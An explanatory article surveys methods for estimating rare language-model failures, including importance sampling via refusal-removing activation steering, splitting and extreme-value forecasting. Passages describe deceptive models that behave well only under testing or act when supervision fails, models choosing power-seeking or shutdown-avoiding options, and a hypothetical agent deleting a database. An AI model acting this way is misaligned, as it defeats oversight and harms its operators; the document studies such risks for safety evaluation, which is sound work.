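# Estimating the Probability of Rare AI Behaviours, and the Standard of What the Model Itself Knows

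## What is being estimated, and why ordinary testing cannot reach it

Low-probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine-learning model will produce a given kind of output, when that output is so rare that running the model at random would almost never show it. Interest in the task comes mostly from work on the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models until harmful answers become uncommon, but a behaviour that no tester has seen may still appear once the public starts to use the model.

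Statisticians and physicists have long estimated the odds of events too rare to wait for, such as airliner accidents. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply some of the same techniques to language models and describe this use as still in its infancy. Later work cites the formal statement of the problem that Wu and Hilton (2024) give in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend.

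### The quantity

Wu and Hilton's problem has three ingredients. An input distribution D fixes which inputs arrive and how often. A model M turns an input x into an output M(x). A test C returns 1 if the output has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate is

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn at random from D.

The property can be simple, such as "the next token is this one", or closer to the harms people fear. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions, where C flags any action that would cause large-scale harm. The Center calls such a C a catastrophe detector, and its mistakes are a separate problem. Vaguer properties can also fit the definition. Wu and Hilton suggest formally defining "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when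 shown the output and asked whether the code has bugs.

The choice of D matters at least as much, because the same model can have a failure rate of one in a thousand on one source of inputs and one in a billion on another. D might be the inputs that real users send, or those produced by a red team, which is a group of people or programs that search for inputs on which a model fails. The Alignment Research Center points out that a red team's procedure defines a distribution over inputs, so one can ask how likely the team is to find a catastrophic input even if it has never found one.

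### Where the chance comes from

Language models usually add randomness of their own. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. At "temperature 1" it draws according to those probabilities. At "temperature 0", also known as greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. If the model can also search the web or run code, what comes back is a further source of chance. A fuller version of the quantity is therefore

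Pr[ C(M(x, s, e)) = 1 ],

where x is the input, s the luck of the token draws and e whatever the outside world returns.

Most studies hold one of these fixed and let another vary, which changes what they estimate. Wu and Hilton work at temperature 0, so all the randomness comes from the inputs, and they estimate the share of inputs that lead the model to one particular token. Dorman and colleagues instead keep a single prompt, the opening of a children's story about a rhinoceros, and estimate how often the random completions become very hard to read. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also take one query at a time, but estimate how often the answers are harmful.

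*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) connects the two kinds of question. It defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, and studies how this probability varies across queries. In these terms, the overall quantity is the average elicitation probability over D, if we ignore the outside world.

Greedy decoding and sampling can give completely different results. Suppose a model gives some token a 1 percent probability on every prompt, and always gives another token more. Greedy decoding will never produce that token, while sampling will produce it about once in a hundred tries. Angell and colleagues measured such a gap on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers per request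 at temperature 1, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, it rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These are small open models and an automatic judge classified the answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the increases are large enough that it is hard to treat a single answer per prompt as a measurement of risk.

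Two models with the same average failure rate over D can also differ in ways that matter. Suppose one answers every query harmfully one time in a million, while the other always answers harmfully on one query in a million and never on the rest. Over a billion fresh queries from D, both produce about a thousand failures. But a person who finds a bad query for the second model can repeat the failure at will, and the developer can look for that query and fix the model's response to it. The first model has no particular query to exploit or fix, though greedy decoding would usually suppress its failures.

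The outside world complicates the estimate. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, observes that if a chatbot may search the web while it writes, any estimate of its behaviour must include an estimate of what it will find online. Stating a distribution for e as well would make the question definite again, but a realistic distribution for the internet would be very hard to write down.

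### The arithmetic of counting

The obvious way to estimate the probability of a behaviour is naive sampling, which means running the model many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. If the true probability is p, the chance that the behaviour never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p as roughly 3/n. So if the behaviour never occurs in 10,000 runs, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its probability is below about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that bound to one in ten million would take about 30 million runs, again with no occurrences.

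The test provides almost no information about failure rates below the bound. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs would pass the 10,000-run test about 90 percent of the time, and a model that fails once in a trillion would pass practically always. A clean result therefore barely helps distinguish the two, although the second model fails ten million times less often.

Estimating a probability takes more runs than bounding it. For a failure with probability p, the relative standard error of its observed frequency in n runs is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Reducing that error to 10 percent takes about 100 observed failures, which means about 100 million runs for a behaviour with probability one in a million.

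| True probability | Chance that 10,000 runs show nothing | Runs for 10 percent relative error | Events a day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 100 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 billion | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 100 billion | 1 |

Researchers can run this many samples on very small networks. Wu and Hilton ran transformers of one to four layers on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each input distribution, to get reference values for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A one-in-a-billion token would still appear only about four times, which leaves a relative error near 50 percent. Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million completions from an 8-million-parameter story-writing model, and many bins in the tails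 of their histogram stayed empty. Almost no tester could run a large model a hundred million times when each run takes hours and each output needs careful evaluation by C.

### Why such small probabilities matter

The plainest reason is volume of use. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, a behaviour with probability one in ten million would occur about 250 times a day. Traffic has probably grown since. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI now claims more than 1 billion active users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50 percent more messages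 a day six months after they sign up than at the start.

Multiplying the probability of a harmful output by the number of queries gives the average number of harmful outputs, but the actual number varies. Angell and colleagues mention the case of a model with a million queries a day and a harm rate of one in a million. Such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but about 37 percent of days would pass without any. The average is what matters for most misbehaviour, but if an action is so destructive that it must never happen, we need to know the probability that it happens even once over the model's life. Ordinary training gives little assurance about that probability because, as Wu and Hilton argue, a model may run on many more inputs in deployment than it did in training.

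The multiplication also assumes that users send the same kind of inputs as the testers did. If they do not, a rate measured in testing can be wrong by a large factor, whatever the volume. An input that would appear once in a billion test prompts can become routine after somebody publishes it as a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat a model's safety training. The rate can also be wrong without an adversary, because a model may have learned a goal that matches the intended one on its training inputs but differs from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In such cases, a tiny probability on the test distribution is useful mainly as a warning that bad inputs exist.

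A model may also behave well only while it believes it is being tested, which is usually called deceptive alignment. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes a related danger, that a system intending to subvert supervision may act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. How close present models come to this is disputed. *Returning to ARC*, by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, states that AI systems are already fully aware when people evaluate them, but it presents this as a premise, without measurements, and such awareness is only one of the conditions for deception.

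The Alignment Research Center argues that even crude probability estimates could help here. A deceptive model has to judge whether each input is a test or a real opportunity, and even a model that is good at this will presumably make occasional mistakes. It therefore has some small probability of acting catastrophically on a broad enough distribution of test inputs. A benign model has a far smaller probability, since a plan that causes a catastrophe is too complex to produce by accident. An estimator would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish these two probabilities. The argument assumes that the detector has some chance of recognising the catastrophe and that the distribution gives some weight to the inputs that would trigger it. The Center adds that the argument also covers a model that cannot recognise tests, since it could misbehave at random, at a constant rate low enough to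 get through training and high enough to succeed eventually in deployment.

### What would make an estimate right

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that 1 percent of the events given a probability of 1 percent occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can check it from a single one. A method that assigns every behaviour the same probability, the average over all of them, is calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell a dangerous behaviour from a harmless one. A credence is the probability that an agent itself assigns to an event, whether or not it states it. A person who takes an umbrella without ever having thought about the odds of rain has some sort of credence that it will rain, and that credence may be badly calibrated.

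An estimate might aim at the true frequency of misbehaviour, the probability implied by the model's weights, or the probability the model itself believes. *Low Probability Estimation* imagines a model that misbehaves whenever a prompt is at once extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. The true frequency of misbehaviour depends on how often people write such prompts. The probability implied by the weights depends on what they encode about such prompts. They may encode some tendency for unkind prompts to be untrue as well, or nothing about it, and an analysis of the network could recover no more than that. The model itself may have no credence about how often it will meet such a prompt, whereas a model waiting for a particular signal before it acts would, as *Low Probability Estimation* notes, have some implicit or explicit probability that the signal will come. The Alignment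 Research Center hopes that matching the model's own knowledge would be enough for safety, even where the true frequency cannot be estimated.

Researchers have suggested four broad ways to estimate the probability without an impossibly large number of runs. Importance sampling changes the model or its inputs until the behaviour is common, then reweights every sample to correct for the change. Another approach measures failures that are rare but still observable and extrapolates to those too rare to observe. The Alignment Research Center would compute the probability from the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes internally on a given input), without needing an example of the behaviour. Its *ARC progress update* (2025) calls this approach deductive and sampling inductive. Finally, the model may already contain a good estimate of its own behaviour, which researchers could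 ask it for or read from its activations.

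## Making the behaviour common and correcting for it

Statisticians have used importance sampling for decades, and in 2026 several groups applied it to the full outputs of language models. They sampled outputs from an altered model that misbehaves often, then corrected for the alteration.

The advantage of this method is that the estimate rests on real examples. Every harmful output that counts towards it is a text the original model could have written, and the tester knows how much the alteration inflated its probability. The tester does not have to assume that rare failures follow the same curve as more common ones, or that an analysis of the network's internals is complete. The altered model can be fairly crude. As long as it can still produce every kind of failure, the correction removes the distortion on average, and more samples reduce the error.

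The examples also show what the failure looks like. Dorman and colleagues read the least readable stories from their children's story model and found that many were one syllable repeated over and over, including a story about a friend named "Trurururu". The model gives such text a high probability, although no person would write it.

The methods below all take a fixed prompt, whereas Wu and Hilton apply the same correction to random inputs.

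### Reweighting

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model responds to the prompt with the text x, and let h(x) be 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is not. The probability we want is the sum of p(x) over all harmful texts:

μ = Σ p(x) h(x).

Now choose a second distribution q, the proposal, in which harmful texts are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

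μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw k texts from the proposal, give each one the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and compute

estimate = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ).

If the proposal produces some harmful text a million times as often as the original model does, each appearance of that text counts as one millionth of an occurrence.

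The weight is easy to compute because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. Suppose a harmful answer has ten tokens, and the original model gives each one 30 percent of the probability that the proposal gives it. The weight is then 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Because these ratios multiply, the weights vary more widely as outputs get longer.

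Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers from a proposal and finds that 200 are harmful, with a mean weight of 5 in a million. Their weights add up to 200 × 0.000005 = 0.001. Dividing by all 1,000 draws, including the harmless ones, gives an estimate of one in a million. If the tester had drawn 1,000 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

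How precise this estimate is depends on how much the 200 weights differ from each other. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the error into two parts. If r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful, and V is the variance of the weights among harmful outputs divided by the square of their mean, then

(relative standard error)² = (1/k) · [ (1 − r)/r + V/r ].

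If all 200 weights in the example were equal, V would be zero and the relative error would be about 6 percent. Naive sampling would need 250 million runs to match that error. But if the standard deviation of the weights were ten times their mean, the relative error would rise to about 71 percent, because a few heavily weighted answers would determine most of the estimate.

By the formula, the ideal proposal would produce only harmful texts, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single draw would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires already knowing μ, so a practical one can only try to raise the probability of all harmful texts by roughly the same factor.

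### A failure that the samples do not reveal

Suppose the original model can answer some request harmfully in two ways. Once in a million answers it gives plain instructions, and nine times in a million it hides the same instructions in a short story, so the true probability of harm is ten in a million. The tester's proposal gives plain instructions 20 percent of the time but never writes the stories. A thousand draws from it will look just like the example above, with 200 harmful answers, a mean weight of 5 in a million and an estimate of one in a million. This estimate is a tenth of the true value, and drawing more samples will only make the tester more confident in it.

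The usual diagnostics do not help. The weights of the plain instructions may be almost equal, in which case the error formula would give a small error. A tester could also check that the weights of all outputs, harmful and harmless, average 1, as they should if the proposal covers everything. Here they would average 0.999991, which is too close to 1 to tell apart with any practical sample size.

In practice, altered language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability is nearly as bad. Suppose the proposal writes the stories once in 100 million answers. The method is then formally unbiased. But of every 100,000 testers who each draw a thousand answers, about 99,999 will see no story and report roughly one in a million. The remaining tester will see one story with a weight of 900 and report a probability of about 90 percent. The average of these reports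 is the correct ten in a million, but someone who can run the test only once will almost certainly report about a tenth of that.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and stress that a tester cannot rule it out from the observed weights. For example, they tried to estimate how often a small model would write the token "TheNitrome", which has a probability of about one in ten billion. Its estimates were the worst of any token they plotted, and most were far too low. Yet it also showed the largest improvement over naive sampling, measured by mean squared relative error. An underestimate can add at most 1 to that measure, while an overestimate can add any amount. They therefore prefer to report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in the worst 5 percent of runs.

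### Building a proposal

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by activation steering, which means changing a network's activations while it runs. They recorded a model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged each set, and took the difference between the averages to get a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations at every layer and token produces a version of the model that refuses less often, without any training.

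Strong steering makes harmful answers common, but it also makes them less like the harmful answers the original model would give, so the weights become uneven. The researchers limit this in two further ways. They can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's at each step, and they can let the steered model write only the first few tokens and have the original model write the rest. The later tokens then do not affect the weight, because both models give them the same probability. The researchers test combinations of these settings on a tenth of the queries and use the best one for all of them.

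Dorman and colleagues leave the model as it is and change which of its outputs they collect. They need a graded score φ(x) instead of a yes-or-no test, and they use a readability index that rises as a text gets harder to read. They then sample from a "tilted" distribution in which high-scoring texts are more likely:

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λφ(x)) / Z(λ).

With λ = 1, for example, each extra point on the index multiplies a text's relative probability by about 2.7. The constant Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

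No model produces this distribution directly, so the researchers reach it by repeated editing. They take a finished story, cut it at a random point, let the original model write a new ending, and accept the new version with a probability that depends on how the score changed. After enough edits, the resulting stories follow the tilted distribution. The researchers repeat this for ten strengths of tilt in each direction, then combine the results with 200,000 ordinary stories using a method from computational chemistry that estimates the unknown constants along with the weights. The original model's probability p(x) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and denominator of each weight, so the calculation requires only the texts and their scores.

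Yang and colleagues train the proposal using a method called Iterative Unalignment. It adds a small set of adjustable parameters to the model and trains them to increase a "surrogate", a quantity that tends to rise as the behaviour becomes more likely. If the behaviour is writing a certain token, the surrogate is the log-probability of that token, averaged over all positions in the output. The method penalises large departures from the original model at any token, and strengthens this penalty when the observed importance weights become too uneven.

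This training requires no examples of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues consider that an advantage over steering, which they say depends on examples that may be too rare to find. Their objection to steering seems only partly right. Angell and colleagues compute the refusal direction from harmful requests, which anybody can write, rather than from harmful answers. But their procedure for choosing the settings does need some harmful answers, so it may fail for behaviours that stay rare even in a steered model.

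Iterative Unalignment has a different weak point, the choice of surrogate. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Since the delete command is necessary for this failure, they suggest a surrogate that rewards the command alone. The proposal would also produce many failed attempts without the permissions, which wastes samples but does no other harm. A surrogate that favours only some of the ways to delete the data would be much worse because it would cause under-coverage, and the penalty could not bring back the routes that the surrogate does not reward.

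### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues tested their steered proposals by comparing estimates from 1,000 draws per query with naive estimates from 10,000. The estimates generally agreed, and they report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 draws, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They ran a similar test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 leading questions for each and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Importance sampling did at least as well as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

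The naive estimates are a rough standard, however. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in a thousand. The comparison also excludes every query for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful, so it provides almost no evidence about probabilities below one in 10,000.

The paper nevertheless reports much smaller values. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, it puts the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion. When another model reworded the question slightly, the estimate rose to 1.5 in a thousand. The first estimate may be correct, but one would also expect such a low number if the steered model missed the main ways in which Phi-4 answers the original question harmfully. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate on the same question is exactly zero, which means only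 that the sample contained no harmful answer.

There is better evidence that the estimates can identify dangerous wordings. Angell and colleagues generated 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without designing any of them as attacks. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For 100 of the requests, they then sampled 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and 100 to the wording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the requests in their original wording and to 61 percent in the highest-estimate wording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5 to 31 percent. These results also suggest that an estimate for one prompt may be of little use in predicting how a model will answer a user who asks the same thing in other words.

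Dorman and colleagues compared tilted and naive sampling, using about 400 million generated tokens for each. Tilted sampling reached parts of the distribution that were orders of magnitude rarer, and its confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates. But when the researchers doubled the number of editing steps, some tail estimates changed by almost 100%. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude, which is reasonable, though they had no independent values to compare with where naive sampling found nothing.

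Yang and colleagues chose their test events to solve this problem. In most of them, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Ordinary runs are enough to estimate the true probability of such an event very precisely. For each run, one adds up the probabilities that the model gave the target token at each step, stopping when the token appears or the output ends. The average of this sum over many runs estimates the probability of the event, and every run contributes to it even if the token never appears. For the rarest events reported, with probabilities close to one in a billion, the estimated error in this reference value is around 1 percent.

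The full evaluation covers 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples on average to bring 95 percent of its estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Naive sampling needed about 92 million. With only 128 samples, 95 percent of Iterative Unalignment's estimates for the rarest events on GPT-2 Small were within a factor of about 15 of the truth.

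These sample counts do not include training. Each proposal takes 38,400 training outputs, and the researchers train a new one for every event. Including training reduces the saving in computing time for the 50-token events from a factor of over 80,000 to about 950. For more common events, training takes more computing than it saves. For example, GPT-2 Small writes "the", "was" and "and" in that order, within ten tokens, about once in 390 outputs. To estimate this, Iterative Unalignment needed a twelfth as many samples as naive sampling but about 60 times as much computing.

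The savings also shrink as the event becomes more complicated. When three given words had to appear in a fixed order, the method at best needed 2,090 times fewer samples, or 35 times less computing. When the words could come in any order, it needed 196 times fewer samples and 11 times less computing. The proposal then has to cover several orderings, so there are more ways to miss part of the event. When the penalty was too weak, some proposals collapsed onto a few easy outputs and severely underestimated the probability, as in the stories example.

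Yang and colleagues also tested Dorman and colleagues' tilted sampling on the token events they had used for their own method, and gave it 38 percent more computing. It estimated moderately common events accurately but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues argue that a chain that changes a text one piece at a time has trouble reaching isolated kinds of output. However, they are a rival group, and their events do not suit tilting particularly well. Dorman and colleagues themselves say that tilting needs a score that varies smoothly, whereas a token is either present or absent.

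Importance sampling can reach probabilities near one in a billion when the event is simple and has a good surrogate. A surrogate for a single token covers every route to the event, because every route ends in that token. It is harder to be sure that a surrogate for "gives dangerous advice" or "sabotages the project" covers every route, and no test with known probabilities exists yet for behaviours of that kind.

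### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting makes rare events reachable without an altered model. If a behaviour can only happen after a series of intermediate steps, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step given the one before. Three stages with a 1 percent chance each give

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

Suppose an AI agent can delete a company's database only after it obtains an administrator's password and then opens the live system. A tester starts 10,000 runs, and the agent obtains the password in about 100 of them. The tester saves those runs at that point and continues each one 100 times with fresh random draws. The agent opens the live system in about 100 of these 10,000 continuations. The tester saves and continues those in the same way, and the agent deletes the database in about 100 of the new continuations. Multiplying the three fractions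 gives an estimated probability of about one in a million. If the saved runs at each stage are equally likely to reach the next one, this estimate has a relative error of about 17 percent after 30,000 partial runs. Naive sampling would need about 33 million complete runs to achieve the same error.

In practice, the error will be larger, because some saved runs are much more likely than others to lead to the deletion, and many of the final runs will share the same early history. Each stage must also be necessary for the deletion. If the agent could delete the database without the password, through a forgotten maintenance script, the product of the three probabilities would omit that route, and the results would not show the omission.

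Weighted Ensemble sampling is a form of splitting that keeps track of every run, including those that seem to be going nowhere. It dates from simulations of protein molecules in the 1990s. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it to text. The procedure starts with a fixed number of empty outputs of equal weight and repeats three steps:

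1. The original model extends every partial output by a few tokens.
2. The partial outputs go into groups according to how likely they seem to lead to the behaviour.
3. Each group receives about the same number of places for the next round. Small groups fill theirs by copying outputs, large groups drop some of theirs, and the total weight of each group stays the same.

When the outputs are complete, the estimate is the total weight of those that show the behaviour.

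For example, there might be 100 half-written stories with a weight of 0.01 each, of which 98 seem harmless and 2 seem to be turning nasty. After the third step, there are 50 of each. The harmless ones weigh 0.0196 each and the nasty ones 0.0004. If five of the nasty ones end up toxic and no other stories do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 percent.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the outputs are grouped, but the grouping has a large effect on the error. A toxicity score is not very informative when a story is only a few words long, so they first group outputs with similar activations and switch to the score later. They tested several versions on a 33-million-parameter story model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. The best version was about twice as efficient as naive sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less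 than half as efficient as naive sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient.

A factor of two is modest, and the comparison with other methods is very noisy. The reference probability comes from about a million ordinary stories, of which only about 13 were toxic, so its relative error is nearly 30 percent. Across repeated runs, the estimates from the best version averaged 13 in a million with a spread of 20 in a million. The paper reports that some versions came within 1 to 4 percent of the reference, but there is too much noise to conclude from these figures that one method is more accurate than another. Liu and colleagues' implementation of the steering method of Angell and colleagues had a spread of 37 in a million, more than the 29 in a million expected from naive sampling with the same number of stories.

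The tests on larger models are also inconclusive. With 1,024 samples per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference than steering did in all three categories of harmful request that the paper reports in detail. But the harmful answers were not rare. They made up 2.6 and 3.8 percent of the model's ordinary answers in two of the categories, so naive sampling would probably have done about as well.

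Weighted Ensemble has a more convincing advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues set up each method to estimate the probability of very toxic stories, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples to estimate the probability of the wider class. That probability was about 29 in 100,000. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations came within about 2 percent of it, while steering gave 12 in 100,000 and another proposal-based method gave 11. Both of these methods under-covered the wider class because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories and missed many of the milder ones. This could matter in practice because developers often revise what they count as harmful.

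### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Altered model | Guide to the behaviour | Rarest probability checked | Saving over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Weights and token probabilities | Yes, steered | Harmful and harmless examples | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Tilted sampling | Outputs only | No | A smoothly graded score | About 1 in a million | No single figure |
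| Iterative Unalignment | Weights and token probabilities | Yes, trained for each event | A trainable surrogate | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for GPT-2 Small events rarer than 1 in 10 million |
| Weighted Ensemble | Outputs; activations improve it | No | A measure of progress | About 1 in 80,000 | About 2 times fewer samples |

Developers can use any of these methods on their own models. Outside testers usually lack the weights, so they are limited to tilted sampling or Weighted Ensemble with a score computed from the text. Both methods continue partial outputs, so the provider must also let testers resume a half-written answer. In the table, the largest savings come from the method that needs the most access and the most specific idea of what the failure will look like, while the methods that need less have so far shown smaller or less certain gains.

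All four also depend on the test that decides whether an output is harmful, and importance sampling can be very sensitive to mistakes in that test. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they use as judges are fallible. An ordinary, harmless answer often has a weight near 1, because the proposal produces it about as often as the original model does. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer among 1,000 draws, the estimate rises by about one in a thousand. In the example of the 200 harmful answers, that mistake would make the estimate a thousand times too high.

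## Forecasting rare failures from less rare ones

Extrapolation lets a tester estimate the probability of a rare failure without having to produce one. The tester measures how the risk changes over a range where it is large enough to measure, looks for a regular trend, and extends the trend beyond that range. Hydrologists do much the same when they use a century of river records to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood.

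Extrapolation has a safety advantage over importance sampling because it can work from near misses, while importance sampling works by making failures common. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Extrapolation can also cover a whole population of queries at once, whereas most reweighting methods estimate the risk of one prompt at a time.

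### From a thousand queries to a million

Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests. An ordinary test counts 1,000 identical passes, but the model may have come much closer to complying with some requests than with others. Jones and colleagues measure this closeness by the elicitation probability p(x) of each query x, and study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

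Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

Pr[ p(x) ≥ Q(n) ] = 1/n.

If we know Q(n) for large n, we can forecast three kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which should be close to Q(n). The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50 percent. The aggregate risk is the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once.

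The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main theorems is that if the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel family applies here. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, they first convert it to an elicitation score, which has no upper limit:

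ψ = −log(−log p).

If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the log of the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line:

log Pr[ score > ψ ] ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

A tester estimates the elicitation probabilities of the evaluation queries, converts the ten highest to scores, and fits this line to them by least squares. One query in n should then score above −(log n + b)/a, which the tester converts back to a probability.

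The theorem does not show that the Gumbel family is the right one, so Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with scaling laws, in which a language model's average error falls as a power of the computing used to train it. Like training, searching through more queries for the most dangerous one is a kind of optimisation, so its results might improve in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it is accurate.

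### A small forecast

In this invented example, a tester measures 1,000 queries and finds that the highest elicitation probability is one in 1,000, or 10⁻³, and the tenth highest is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The real method fits the ten highest values, but these two are enough to show the arithmetic.

About one query in 100 reaches the lower value, and about one in 1,000 reaches the higher. So when the queries become ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with every further factor of ten.

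| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 29% |

In a deployment of a million queries, the 1,000 most dangerous queries would together produce about three harmful answers on average, which puts the aggregate risk at at least about 95 percent. Even the worst query would probably get a safe answer, because only about one query in 100 billion would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

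The forecast is sensitive to the few highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation. If the highest had been one in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, the forecast for a billion queries would have been 9 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested misuse, using 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out a piece of dangerous information. The researchers removed queries that contained the answer's key word. They then computed the probability that each of the models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both) would respond with one specific harmful sentence. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the model and no sampling.

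The forecasts used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were.

They also tested misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The 100,000 varying inputs were system prompts (the instructions developers write to adapt a model to a job), and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option. The table compares the forecasts with a simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from it.

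| Forecast | Average error, tail line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so the average error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually fairly good and occasionally very wrong, and a tester can't tell from the forecast which case applies. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

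The direction of the errors is more reassuring, as the tail line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, rather than delay a safe one.

The forecasts also helped to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

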